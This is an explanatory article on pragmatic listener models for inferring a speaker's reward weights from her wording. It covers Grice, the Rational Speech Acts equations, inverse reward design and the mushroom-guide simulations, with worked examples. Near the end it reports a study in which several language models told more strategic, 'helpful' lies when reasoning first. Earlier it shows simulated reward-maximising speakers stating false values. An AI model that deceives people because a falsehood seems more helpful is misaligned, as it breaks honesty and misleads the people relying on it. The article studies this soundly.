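# Inferring a speaker's reward function from how preferences are phrased: pragmatic listener models

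## What does the wording of a preference reveal beyond the choice it names?

A pragmatic listener model is a mathematical account of how a hearer can work out what a speaker wants from the words she picks. The hearer, who may be a person or a computer program, assumes that the speaker had a reason for her words. The hearer then considers what she could have said instead and infers which preferences would have made her words a sensible choice. Cognitive scientists built the first such models to explain how people understand more than a sentence literally states. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have since adapted them to help machines learn what people want.

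Suppose a traveller asks a booking agent for "the JetBlue one" when she could have called the same flight "the cheap one". If she tends to mention what matters to her, her wording is evidence about how to book her next trip, when the JetBlue flight may be the expensive one. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a flight-booking game around a similar example in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*.

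### Preferences as weights

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. The studies of reward inference from language mostly use a very simple form, a weighted sum of features. Each option a has features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, often just 1 or 0 (the flight is JetBlue or it is not). Each feature has a weight, and the score of the option is

R(a, w) = w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a) + … + wₖφₖ(a)

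The reward weights w represent the speaker's preferences. A traveller with weights (2, 0) on (JetBlue, cheap) cares only about the airline, and one with weights (1, 1) cares equally about airline and price. A weighted sum of features cannot express a preference for JetBlue only on long flights unless it includes a feature for that combination.

The setting is usually a contextual bandit, in which an agent chooses one option from a set and may then choose again from a new set. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of mushroom picking. A forager picks one mushroom from a patch and receives a reward that depends on features such as whether it is green or striped. Her choice doesn't affect what grows in the next patch. This separates learning a reward function from planning a long course of action to maximise it. Choosing flights works the same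 way.

People are bad at writing down the weights in their own reward functions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still assumes that a designer's true reward function is too complex to codify exactly, so that an artificial agent ends up optimising an approximation. One of the most established alternatives to asking people for their weights is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches someone act, assumes that she acts at least roughly in her own interest, and looks for reward functions under which her behaviour would have been a good idea.

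A choice is usually consistent with many reward functions. Suppose that one flight on offer is both JetBlue and cheap, and that the others are neither. Suppose also that the agent initially considers three weightings of (JetBlue, cheap) equally likely: (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The traveller takes the JetBlue flight. That flight scores 2 under all three weightings and the others score 0, so her choice was equally probable under each, and each weighting's probability stays at 1/3.

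Sumers and colleagues describe this lack of identifiability as a fundamental problem for learning from observed actions. Further observations help only if the options separate the features, as on a day when JetBlue is expensive and a rival is cheap. The learner can create such a case by asking the traveller to compare two invented flights. It can also make the stronger assumption that she acts or speaks to inform whoever is watching. Applied to language, this assumption has a long history in philosophy.

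### From Grice's maxims to three equations

H. P. Grice, a philosopher of language, asked how a remark can convey more than its words mean. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he imagines two people discussing a friend who has started work at a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but he may have implied that the friend is the sort of person who gives in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice coined the word *implicature* for what a speaker implies without saying it.

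Grice's explanation was that conversation is to some degree cooperative. Participants expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. He called this expectation the Cooperative Principle and divided it into maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and arguably no more, say what they have grounds to believe, stay relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for something the speaker could have meant that would make it cooperative. Grice wanted to treat talk as a kind of rational behaviour, and he compared it with activities outside language. Someone mending a car who needs four screws, for example, expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. Grice had framed the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, and he conceded that this was too narrow. He wrote that the scheme should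 also cover "influencing or directing the actions of others", which includes giving an instruction to a booking agent.

The maxims proved hard to turn into a formal theory. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, point out that theories stated in this way predict only the direction of an effect, whereas people's judgements come in degrees. Their alternative, the Rational Speech Acts framework, keeps Grice's view of speech as rational action and replaces the list of maxims with one quantity for the speaker to maximise. In the basic version there are three equations, with u for an utterance and w for the state of the world that the listener wants to know:

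Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ True(u, w) × P(w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u)

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. P(w) is what the listener believed before hearing the utterance. The literal listener uses only the utterance's fixed meaning, ruling out every state in which it is false and keeping the others in their old proportions. The speaker chooses from a set of alternative utterances and favours those that would leave a literal listener most confident of the truth. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this model of the speaker, so a state gains more probability the more likely a speaker in that state would have been to say u.

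The rationality parameter β (Goodman and Frank write it as alpha) sets how reliably the modelled speaker picks the most useful utterance. At β = 0 she picks at random, so her choice of words carries no information. When β is large, she almost always picks the most useful one.

The standard illustration is the sentence "I ate some of the cookies", which most people take to mean that the speaker did not eat all of them, although it is literally true if she did. Suppose there were three cookies, Alice could have said "none", "some" or "all", and Bob starts with no idea how many she ate. A literal listener who hears "some" assigns probability 1/3 each to one, two and three cookies, and one who hears "all" assigns probability 1 to three. If Alice ate all three, "all" has utility ln 1 and "some" has utility ln 1/3, so with β = 1 she says "all" with probability 3/4 and "some" with probability 1/4.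 If she ate one or two, "some" is her only true option. The probabilities of her saying "some" are therefore 1, 1 and 1/4 for one, two and three cookies, which gives Bob posteriors of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The probability that she ate all three falls from the literal listener's 1/3 to 1/9 because "all" would have described that case better and she did not say it.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) showed in *Knowledge and Implicature* that how people interpret "some" depends on what they think the speaker knows. Fifty participants read about people such as Laura, who has received three letters of a type that almost always contains a check. Laura says on the telephone that she has looked at one, two or all three of them, and that some have checks inside. Participants then divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of checks. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet much less on three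 checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, this difference disappeared. (The comparison leaves out trials in which the participant did not believe that Laura's knowledge was as complete, or as partial, as the story suggested.) The word was the same throughout, so the change cannot be explained by a second conventional meaning, "some but not all", that listeners apply without reasoning about the speaker. By the same logic, "the JetBlue one" should carry less information about a traveller's attitude to price if she has not yet seen the prices.

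The equations also predict people's judgments closely, at least in small games. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) showed people three objects that differed in features such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, such as "blue" or "circle". A second group heard that the speaker had used an unknown word and bet on which object she meant, which measured how much each object stood out to begin with. A third group heard the actual word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speaker group's average bets and at 0.99 with the listener group's. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 when predictions of exactly 0 or 100 were excluded, and this lower figure is probably more informative because those extreme cases are easy to predict.

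These results are averages over many participants in games where the experimenter fixed the vocabulary. The inference depends heavily on what else the speaker could have said, and outside the laboratory the listener isn't given a list of those alternatives. In an example from Goodman and Frank, one face has a hat and glasses, another has only glasses, and a third has neither. When a speaker who can mention only one item says "my friend has glasses", people take her to mean the face with only glasses, because "hat" would have singled out the other face with glasses. When they can say more, helpful speakers often say "glasses and no hat", which leaves less to infer. Goodman and Frank say that where the alternatives come from is an open question for the whole framework.

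### The flight again, with words

To apply this model to preferences, we let the unknown state w be the speaker's reward weights. The traveller still wants the flight that is both JetBlue and cheap, and the three weightings are still equally likely. She can say "the JetBlue one" or "the cheap one". We assume that she names a feature with probability proportional to exp(β × that feature's weight), with β = 1.

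With weights (2, 0), she says "the JetBlue one" with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. The probability is 0.12 with weights (0, 2) and 0.5 with weights (1, 1). Since the prior is uniform, the agent gets the posterior by dividing each probability by their sum, 1.5.

| Weights (JetBlue, cheap) | Reward of the chosen flight | Probability after the choice alone | Chance of saying "the JetBlue one" | Probability after hearing it |
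|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The choice of flight alone did not change the agent's beliefs about the weights, but three words made one weighting more than seven times as probable as another. Averaged over the posterior, the weight on JetBlue has risen from 1 to about 1.51, and the weight on cheapness has fallen from 1 to about 0.49. If the next booking is between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap flight on another airline, the agent now has grounds to prefer the JetBlue flight. It would still be unwise to conclude that the traveller does not care about money, because there is still a probability of about 0.41 that cheapness has a positive weight.

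The balanced weighting (1, 1) keeps a probability of one third whatever the value of β, because a traveller who cares equally about both features is equally likely to name either. A larger β only moves probability from (0, 2) to (2, 0), which approach 0 and 2/3. If she says "the JetBlue one" again on a second, similar occasion, and the two utterances are independent given her weights, the posteriors become about 0.75 for (2, 0), 0.24 for (1, 1) and 0.01 for (0, 2). Because β enters the calculation only as a multiplier of the weights, the model can't distinguish a traveller with strong preferences who speaks carelessly from one with mild preferences who speaks carefully. Modellers usually deal with this by fixing β or restricting the range of the weights.

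All of this depends on the rule that the traveller names features in proportion to how much they matter to her. The rule is plausible but so far only assumed, and a listener with the wrong model of the speaker will draw the wrong conclusions. Two broader ideas about human feedback suggest where such a rule might come from.

### Stated rewards and other choices as evidence

The first concerns people who do write a reward function down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function gives no sensible penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function at face value may drive straight through. Their proposal is that the robot should treat the function as an observation about what she wants. The model behind this is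 a model of the designer:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the training environment)

The "true reward earned" is the average score, under the designer's real preferences, of the behaviour her stated function would produce in the environment she had in mind. That environment had no lava, so she would have written the same function whether her true reward function penalised lava or rewarded it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava while it becomes fairly sure about dirt and grass.

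A robot that plans with the average of its beliefs gains nothing from tracking uncertainty, so the robot in these experiments planned for the worst case among reward functions sampled from the posterior. In simulated grid worlds with lava in 5 percent of the test terrain, it entered lava less often than the robot that took its stated reward function literally. Both did worse in a harder version, in which a classifier that had not been trained on lava first sorted the terrain into familiar types. One drawback, acknowledged in the paper, is that a robot that avoids whatever its designer did not foresee will also avoid an unforeseen pot of gold. The stated reward functions came from simulations rather than human designers, so the experiments did not test whether people's mistakes in writing such functions follow the exponential rule.

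Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer to Grice's speaker. The designer chose among alternatives with a purpose and in a context, and the robot should interpret her choice accordingly. Sumers and colleagues reverse the comparison and treat utterances as rewards stated in words. They see two advantages in this. People who could never write a reward function can talk, and a speaker can mention things that are not present, such as a poisonous mushroom the learner has not yet encountered.

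The second idea widens the scheme to nearly everything a person does in front of a machine. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose to read every piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options. The modeller has to specify two things. One is the choice set C, meaning everything the person could have done. The other is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour so that a reward function can score it. The probability that she picks option c is then

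P(c | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ψ(c′))])

where E is an average over the behaviours that c could stand for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Bayes' rule does the rest.

In a demonstration, the options are all the courses of action the person could have shown, and the grounding leaves them unchanged, which gives inverse reinforcement learning. If the options are reward functions and the grounding is the behaviour each would produce in training, the result is inverse reward design. The formula also covers an off switch. The person could have pressed it or done nothing, so pressing it indicates that she thought it better for the robot to stand still than to do whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential form, which is the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for someone whose choices are, on average, within some margin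 of the best available. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. With an infinite β, the formula becomes a set of hard constraints requiring the chosen option to score at least as well as every other.

For language, the choice set is the sentences the person might have said, and each sentence stands for all the behaviours consistent with it. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot is told "Do not go into the water". It could obey by never moving, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. A robot that considers what else the person could have said can therefore rule that reading out. However, the choice set usually isn't observed, and a robot that gets it wrong can infer the wrong preference. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys the expensive peanuts because she never noticed the cheap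 ones, and the robot concludes that she likes flashy packaging.

Jeon and colleagues call their treatment of language equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts framework. The structure is the same, but the speaker in the basic framework wants the listener to have accurate beliefs, while here she wants the listener's behaviour to score well on her reward function. If the traveller cares only about the current booking, she has no reason to prefer either of her phrases, whatever her weights are, because both pick out the same flight and earn the same reward of 2. The posterior therefore stays at one third each, and the listener learns nothing from her wording beyond her choice.

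Now suppose the traveller expects the agent to make one more booking by itself, between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap flight on another airline, and to choose by the feature she named. Saying "the JetBlue one" then gives her today's reward plus her weight on JetBlue, and saying "the cheap one" gives her today's reward plus her weight on cheapness. Today's reward is the same in both totals, so it cancels, and she chooses each phrase with probability proportional to exp(β × weight), the rule that the worked example had to assume. On this account, how much the agent can learn from her phrase depends on how far ahead she was thinking.

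## When does a helpful speaker give an instruction, and when a description?

"The JetBlue one" picks out a flight and also names a feature. Sumers and colleagues model these two functions separately. An instruction names an action, as in "take the spotted red mushroom", and a description gives the value of one feature, as in "spotted is +1". In their model, a guide who knows the value of every mushroom gives one instruction or description to a tourist who knows nothing about mushrooms, and the tourist then chooses for himself. If the guide is a person telling a machine what she wants, the values are her own reward weights.

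The guide wants the tourist to pick good mushrooms, and she cares whether his beliefs are accurate only as far as that helps him do so.

### How a literal listener acts on each

To choose her words, the guide has to predict what the tourist will do with them, and the model assumes that she expects him to take them literally. If she gives an instruction, he takes the named mushroom when it is in the patch and picks at random when it is not. For an instruction that names a*, and a patch s containing |s| mushrooms, his probability of taking mushroom a is

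π(a | u, s) = 1 if a is a*, and 0 otherwise, when a* is in s

π(a | u, s) = 1/|s| for every a, when a* is not in s

Sumers and colleagues call an instruction a partial policy because it specifies what to do in some patches but not others. A tourist who hears "take the spotted red mushroom" draws no conclusion about spotted green ones.

A description changes his beliefs first and his choices second. He discards every set of reward weights that contradicts what he has heard, which leaves him with the literal listener's beliefs L₀(w | u). He then favours the mushrooms with the highest average reward under the sets that remain:

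π(a | u, s) ∝ exp(β_L × Σ R(a, w) L₀(w | u)), summing over all sets of weights w

The weights are whole numbers from −2 to +2, and he at first treats all combinations as equally likely, so the weight he expects for a feature the guide has not mentioned is zero. β_L sets how reliably he picks what looks best to him. Sumers and colleagues fix it at 3 and vary only the speaker's rationality parameter, because the effects of the two are hard to tell apart when both vary.

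With β_L at 3, "spotted is +1" makes the tourist about 20 times (e³) as likely to take a given spotted mushroom as a given one without spots. "Spotted is +2" makes him about 400 times (e⁶) as likely. He therefore acts on descriptions with some noise but carries out instructions without error, which gives instructions a small built-in advantage.

### The horizon

Present utility is the reward that the guide expects from the tourist's next pick, in the patch s that she can see:

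U_present(u | s, w) = Σ π(a | u, s) × R(a, w), summing over the mushrooms a in s

Future utility is the average of the same quantity over every patch he might come to later, weighted by how likely each patch is:

U_future(u | w) = Σ P(s) × U_present(u | s, w), summing over all patches s

The horizon H is the number of picks she expects him to make on the strength of her one remark. He makes one of them in the visible patch and the other H − 1 in patches she cannot see. What he picks has no effect on which patch comes next, so the expected total is U_present + (H − 1) × U_future. Dividing by H gives the average per pick, which is the utility in the model:

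U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

The guide chooses each utterance with probability proportional to exp(β × U). When the horizon H is 1, she is walking beside the tourist, and only the current patch matters. When H is very large, she is more like someone teaching a class on foraging, and the current patch hardly matters. The traveller who expected her agent to make one more booking by itself had a horizon of 2.

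An earlier workshop version, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), points out that the engineer in inverse reward design knows which environment she is designing for, whereas the guide knows only the first patch. The workshop version also leaves out the division by H. This doesn't change which utterance is best, but it makes long-horizon speakers more reliable as well as more far-sighted, because β then multiplies a total that grows with H.

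### Nine mushrooms and 84 patches

In the simulation, each mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. There are nine kinds of mushroom, from spotted green at +3 to striped blue at −3. A patch holds three different kinds, so there are 84 possible patches. The guide can choose among nine instructions, one for each kind, and 30 descriptions, each of which pairs one of the six features with one of five values. Only six of the descriptions are true. Sumers and colleagues set β to 10, so the guide nearly always chooses the utterance with the highest utility.

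At H = 1, a guide who can only give instructions does as well for the tourist as any guide could, because she names the best mushroom in the patch and he takes it. That mushroom is worth +3 in 28 of the 84 patches, +2 in 21, +1 in 25, 0 in 6 and −1 in 4, so he earns an average of 1.75.

The same instruction helps the tourist much less later. Any particular kind of mushroom turns up in only a third of the patches. In the others, he picks at random among the remaining eight kinds, which average slightly below zero if the named one was good. For a mushroom worth r, the future utility of the instruction is r/3 − r/12, or r/4. Even the best instruction, "take the spotted green mushroom", has a future utility of only 0.75. "Green is +2" has a future utility of 1.28, because 64 of the 84 patches contain at least one green mushroom and the tourist can act on the description in nearly all of those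 64.

To apply the formulas to a single patch, suppose the guide and the tourist are looking at a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). The table gives the utility of five things the guide could say. The last column shows future utility alone, which is the limit as the horizon grows.

| Utterance | True? | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 | Future only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
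| "Take the spotted red one" | (instruction) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| "Spotted is +1" | yes | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| "Spotted is +2" | no | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| "Blue is −2" | yes | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | yes | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.28 |

At H = 1, the instruction is the best choice, but only slightly better than an exaggerated description. At H = 4, the best choice is "blue is −2", which steers the tourist away from the worst mushroom here and will be useful again later. From H = 5 onwards, the best choice is "green is +2", even though nothing in this patch is green and the tourist will have to pick at random this time. Sumers and colleagues report the same progression for a patch whose best mushroom is the spotted red one. The speaker targets that mushroom at short horizons, then describes blue and finally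 green as the horizon lengthens.

Averaged over all 84 patches, instructions yield more reward at short horizons and descriptions yield more at longer ones. A guide who can give both stops giving instructions once the horizon is long enough, which in the workshop version means H greater than 2. A guide who can give only instructions stays biased towards the patch in front of her even at H = 10.

The number of options matters too. With three mushrooms in a patch, some feature usually separates the best one from the other two, so descriptions do almost as well as instructions even at H = 1. When Sumers and colleagues put five mushrooms in each patch, the advantage of instructions at short horizons grew, and the simulated speaker chose them more often as the number of options rose. In a patch with all nine kinds, "Take the spotted green mushroom" earns 3, while "green is +2" leaves the tourist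 choosing among three green mushrooms and earns about 2. If every later patch also held all nine kinds, the instruction would be better at any horizon, since the mushroom it names would always be there.

How far this result applies to ordinary speech depends on what counts as an instruction. The simulated guide can name one exact kind of mushroom, but she cannot say "take a green one whenever you see one". Most people would call that an instruction, and the tourist would respond to it almost exactly as he would to "green is +2". So the simulation compares narrow messages with general ones, and the narrow ones all happen to be instructions. Sumers and colleagues mention that later models could include instructions at different levels of abstraction. They also suggest that following instructions may be the best policy when a person's preferences depend on what has happened before, which a fixed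 value for each feature can't express.

### Why a guide who cares only about reward exaggerates

In the table, "spotted is +2" is false but does better than "spotted is +1" at every horizon. The tourist chooses noisily, so the larger number makes him more likely to take the spotted mushroom. If he always took the mushroom that looked best to him, "spotted is +1" would work just as well.

A guide who only wants the tourist to choose well sometimes has reason to go further and state a false value. Suppose the patch holds a solid red mushroom (0), a striped red one (−1) and a spotted blue one (−1). None of the six true descriptions singles out the solid red mushroom. "Blue is −2" leaves two red ones to choose between, and "striped is −1" leaves the solid red and the spotted blue. The false description "solid is +2" leads the tourist to the best mushroom, but it also gives him a belief about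 solid mushrooms that will be no use to him later.

The same group had encountered this problem a year earlier in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021). They simulated three speakers in a world of coloured shapes, whose features had the same range of values as the mushrooms' features. The speakers could only give descriptions. The belief speaker is the standard one from the Rational Speech Acts framework. The action speaker decides which object is best and maximises the log of the probability that the listener takes it. The reward speaker (called "Combined" in the paper) maximises the listener's expected reward, which is the present utility defined above.

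In a game where one object is valuable and the rest are worth nothing, these three speakers all pick at random between the two true descriptions of the target. Most experiments on reference, including Frank and Goodman's with the blue circle, have this structure. The standard model closely fits people's bets in such games, but this is no evidence that speakers care about beliefs for their own sake, because a speaker who cared only about the outcome would say the same things.

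The speakers differ when every object has some value. Sumers and colleagues ran each speaker on all 84 sets of three objects, then with all nine objects in view at once. In both cases they measured how well the listener would do afterwards across all 84 sets.

| Speaker | Objects she considers | Share of true messages | Reward in the set at hand | Reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | three or nine | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
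| Action | three | 0.33 | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Reward | three | 0.36 | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Action | nine | 0.44 | n/a | 0.75 |
| Reward | nine | 0.53 | n/a | 0.95 |

The belief speaker never lies, but she is not much help. All true descriptions are equally informative about the weights, so she chooses among them at random and is as likely to mention a worthless feature as an important one. Listeners to the other two speakers earn more than twice as much reward as hers in the current set, mostly from false messages, but then do slightly worse than hers across all the sets.

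The action and reward speakers differ in how they treat objects other than the best one. In one set of objects, the action speaker gets the listener to take the red circle with probability 0.74, for an expected reward of 0.456. The reward speaker gets him to take it with probability only 0.63, but his expected reward is higher, at 0.482, because she steers him away from a bad blue square.

Some of the false messages in the table come from noise in the speakers' choices. The speakers were not perfect maximisers (β was 3 for the action speaker and 2 for the reward speaker), and a speaker choosing at random among the 30 messages would be truthful only a fifth of the time. Sumers and colleagues also worked out the results for perfect maximisers, the limit as β grows. With three objects in view, the perfect reward speaker is truthful only 49 percent of the time, so about half of her messages are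 false for strategic reasons. Her listener earns 1.67 in the set at hand, not far below the 1.75 that instructions would achieve. With all nine objects in view, she always says "green is +2", which is true, and her listener earns 1.28 across all the sets. The perfect action speaker is indifferent between that message and the false "circle is +2", because both are equally likely to get the listener to take the green circle.

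Sumers and colleagues conclude that speakers who consider a wider range of choices become more truthful. This is correct for their simulation, but it depends on the scale they gave the speakers. Green's true value is +2, which is also the highest value a message can contain, so speakers cannot exaggerate the most useful feature. If the guide could say "green is +3", a noisy tourist would do slightly better with that message, at any horizon. A long horizon mainly changes which feature she talks about. It removes the incentive to invent values that help only in one patch, but not the incentive to overstate a feature that matters everywhere.

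Exaggeration also does little harm because the listener hears one message and knows nothing else, so an inflated value for spots can't distort any comparison with colours. A tourist who already knew that green was worth +2 would be misled by "spotted is +2", because he would think a spotted red mushroom was as good as a solid green one, when it is worth half as much. Guides who talk to the same person more than once would have more reason to be accurate than the guides in the model do.

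### Giving truth a weight of its own

The simulations used no human data. In the mushroom experiment that followed, participants almost always chose true descriptions, even when an exaggerated one would have earned more. A model based only on reward does not predict this, and a model based only on beliefs does not explain why people talk about what is relevant to the listener's choice.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, propose a speaker who values both. They connect the problem with a long dispute over Grice's maxims of truthfulness and relevance. In their account truthfulness concerns the listener's beliefs and relevance concerns his actions. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write out the utility as

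U(u | w, A) = λ × U_helpful + (1 − λ) × U_honest

U_honest is +1 for a true utterance and −1 for a false one. U_helpful is the present utility again, the reward the listener can expect when choosing among the available actions A. A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about telling the truth, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the listener's reward.

This speaker adjusts how accurate she is according to what depends on it. People who are asked the time often round it to the nearest five minutes, but they give the exact time to someone who is setting a watch. In the first of the two mushroom patches discussed above, "spotted is +2" gives the tourist 0.21 more reward than "spotted is +1", but a false statement scores 2 lower on the honesty scale. A guide who always maximised this utility would therefore exaggerate only if λ were above about 0.90. In the second patch, the invented "solid is +2" gives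 0.50 more reward than the best true description, so she would say it if λ were above about 0.80.

In two experiments, Sumers and colleagues used a signalling game in which an utterance could be true without being relevant, or relevant without being true. In the first, participants pursued truthfulness and relevance jointly and did not maximise either alone. In the second, where the two conflicted, participants made a graded trade-off without consistently favouring either. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a documentation page that restates the model as code, lists the best-fitting values of λ for three groups of participants, who were biased towards truth, left unbiased or biased towards relevance. In the first experiment, where participants chose freely among 30 utterances, the values were 0.35, 0.55 and 0.85 respectively. In the second, where participants decided whether to endorse a particular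 utterance, the values were 0.15, 0.75 and 0.90.

Linglib is a secondary source for these figures, but their ordering is the same in both experiments and agrees with the published finding. For unbiased participants, λ rose from 0.55 to 0.75 when the task changed, so we should not treat it as a fixed trait of human speakers. λ also depends on the units of reward. The honesty term is always +1 or −1, so if every mushroom were worth ten times as much, the same λ would describe a speaker who lied far more readily.

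Liu and colleagues had seven language models, including GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, play the tour guide and choose among the 30 descriptions, then fitted the same model to their choices. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and generally helpful. The researchers could compare two models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (training that rewards answers people prefer), and both were more truthful and more helpful afterwards. Asking a model to reason step by step before it answered moved λ towards helpfulness, and the statistical evidence for this shift was extremely strong in four of the seven models. Most of the models lied more when they reasoned first, but far more of their lies were helpful. In their written reasoning, the LLaMA and Mixtral models focused on helping the tourist.

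The 2022 model of instructions and descriptions has no honesty term, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. Its guide would often have preferred to say "spotted is +2" even when the true value was +1. A listener who assumes such a guide has to allow for exaggeration in every description, including truthful ones.

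## How does the listener work back from an utterance to a reward function?

So far the tourist has taken the guide literally. A pragmatic tourist knows how she chooses her words, and asks which reward weights would have led her to choose the ones he heard. If he also knows her horizon, Sumers and colleagues write his beliefs as

L₁(w | s, u, H) ∝ S₁(u | w, s, H) × P(w)

This is the third Rational Speech Acts equation, with the guide's rule for choosing utterances as S₁.

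### The steps in a small patch

The mushroom world has six features with five possible values each, which makes 15,625 candidate sets of weights, but three are enough to show the steps. Suppose the patch holds a spotted red mushroom, a solid green one and a striped blue one. The tourist thinks the weights on (spotted, red) are equally likely to be (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), and knows every other weight is 0. So the spotted red mushroom is worth 2 under all three candidates and the others are worth 0, as with the flight that was both JetBlue and cheap. The guide can say "take the spotted red one", "spotted is +2" or "red is +2". As in the earlier simulations, β is 10 and β_L is 3.

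The tourist starts with one candidate, say (2, 0), and works out how useful each utterance would be to a guide with those weights. Suppose her horizon is 4. If she said "spotted is +2", a literal listener would take the spotted red mushroom almost every time, for a present utility of 1.99. In later patches, the literal listener would end up with a spotted mushroom about 76 percent of the time, for a future utility of 1.52. Weighting the present utility by a quarter and the future utility by three quarters gives a total of 1.64. The same calculation gives 1.25 for the instruction and 1.00 for "red is +2". To find the probability that she would say each one, the tourist multiplies each utility by β, exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum. He then repeats this for the other two candidates.

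| Weights (spotted, red) | "Spotted is +2", H = 1 | "Spotted is +2", H = 4 | Instruction, H = 1 | Instruction, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| (0, 2) | 0.32 | 0.002 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Next he multiplies each probability in the relevant column by the prior. The prior is the same for all three candidates here, so he only has to divide each entry by the column total. If he hears "spotted is +2" and knows that H is 4, his probabilities for them become 0.71, 0.29 and 0.001.

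The listener still gives (1, 1) a probability of 0.29, although "spotted is +2" is false under those weights and a literal listener would have ruled them out. He does this because a guide who cares only about reward may exaggerate. Similarly, with the full set of candidates, the pragmatic listener of Sumers and colleagues hears "spotted is +1" and still finds it quite plausible that spots are worth +2.

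If he hears the instruction instead, and H is 4, his beliefs become 0.08, 0.83 and 0.08. A far-sighted guide who cared only about spots would almost certainly have said that she likes spots. For a guide who likes spots and redness equally, no single feature is much more useful to describe, so she is more willing to name the mushroom.

When H is 1, neither utterance changes his beliefs, because all three utterances work about equally well today whatever the weights are. With all 15,625 candidates, even a short-sighted instruction suggests that the spotted red mushroom is better than its neighbours, and therefore that spots and redness are probably worth more than the features of the mushrooms she passed over.

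Finally, the tourist chooses a mushroom using the same rule as before, but averages each mushroom's reward over his new beliefs instead of the literal ones. An instruction can now guide him in patches where the named mushroom is missing and a literal tourist would pick at random.

### When the horizon is unknown

People rarely announce how far ahead they are thinking. Sumers and colleagues therefore define a second pragmatic listener, who considers every combination of weights and horizon and then adds up the probabilities over horizons:

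L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ S₁(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w), summing over all horizons H

Suppose the tourist thinks horizons of 1 and 4 are equally likely. For each candidate, he adds the probabilities that the guide would say what he heard at each horizon, then divides by the total for all candidates. After "spotted is +2", for example, (2, 0) gets 0.32 + 0.98 = 1.30 out of a total of 2.34, which gives it a probability of 0.55.

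| Weights (spotted, red) | After "spotted is +2", H known to be 4 | After "spotted is +2", H unknown | After the instruction, H known to be 4 | After the instruction, H unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| (1, 1) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| (0, 2) | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The listener can also infer the guide's horizon, H, from the same calculation. The instruction raises the probability that H is 1 from 0.50 to 0.81, because a guide who was thinking about later patches would usually have said something more general. The description raises the probability that H is 4 only to 0.59, because either description picks out the best mushroom in this patch, so a guide with a horizon of 1 is almost as willing to describe as to instruct. In a larger patch, where instructions have more of an advantage, a description would be stronger evidence that she was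 thinking further ahead.

Sumers and colleagues illustrate this with an instruction and a description that both direct the listener to the spotted red mushroom. Their listener starts by treating six horizons (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10) as equally likely. After the instruction he leans towards a short horizon, and after the description he leans towards one longer than 1. Only the description singles out spots as valuable. A literal listener would take the same mushroom today after either utterance, but a pragmatic listener's choice tomorrow depends on which one he heard.

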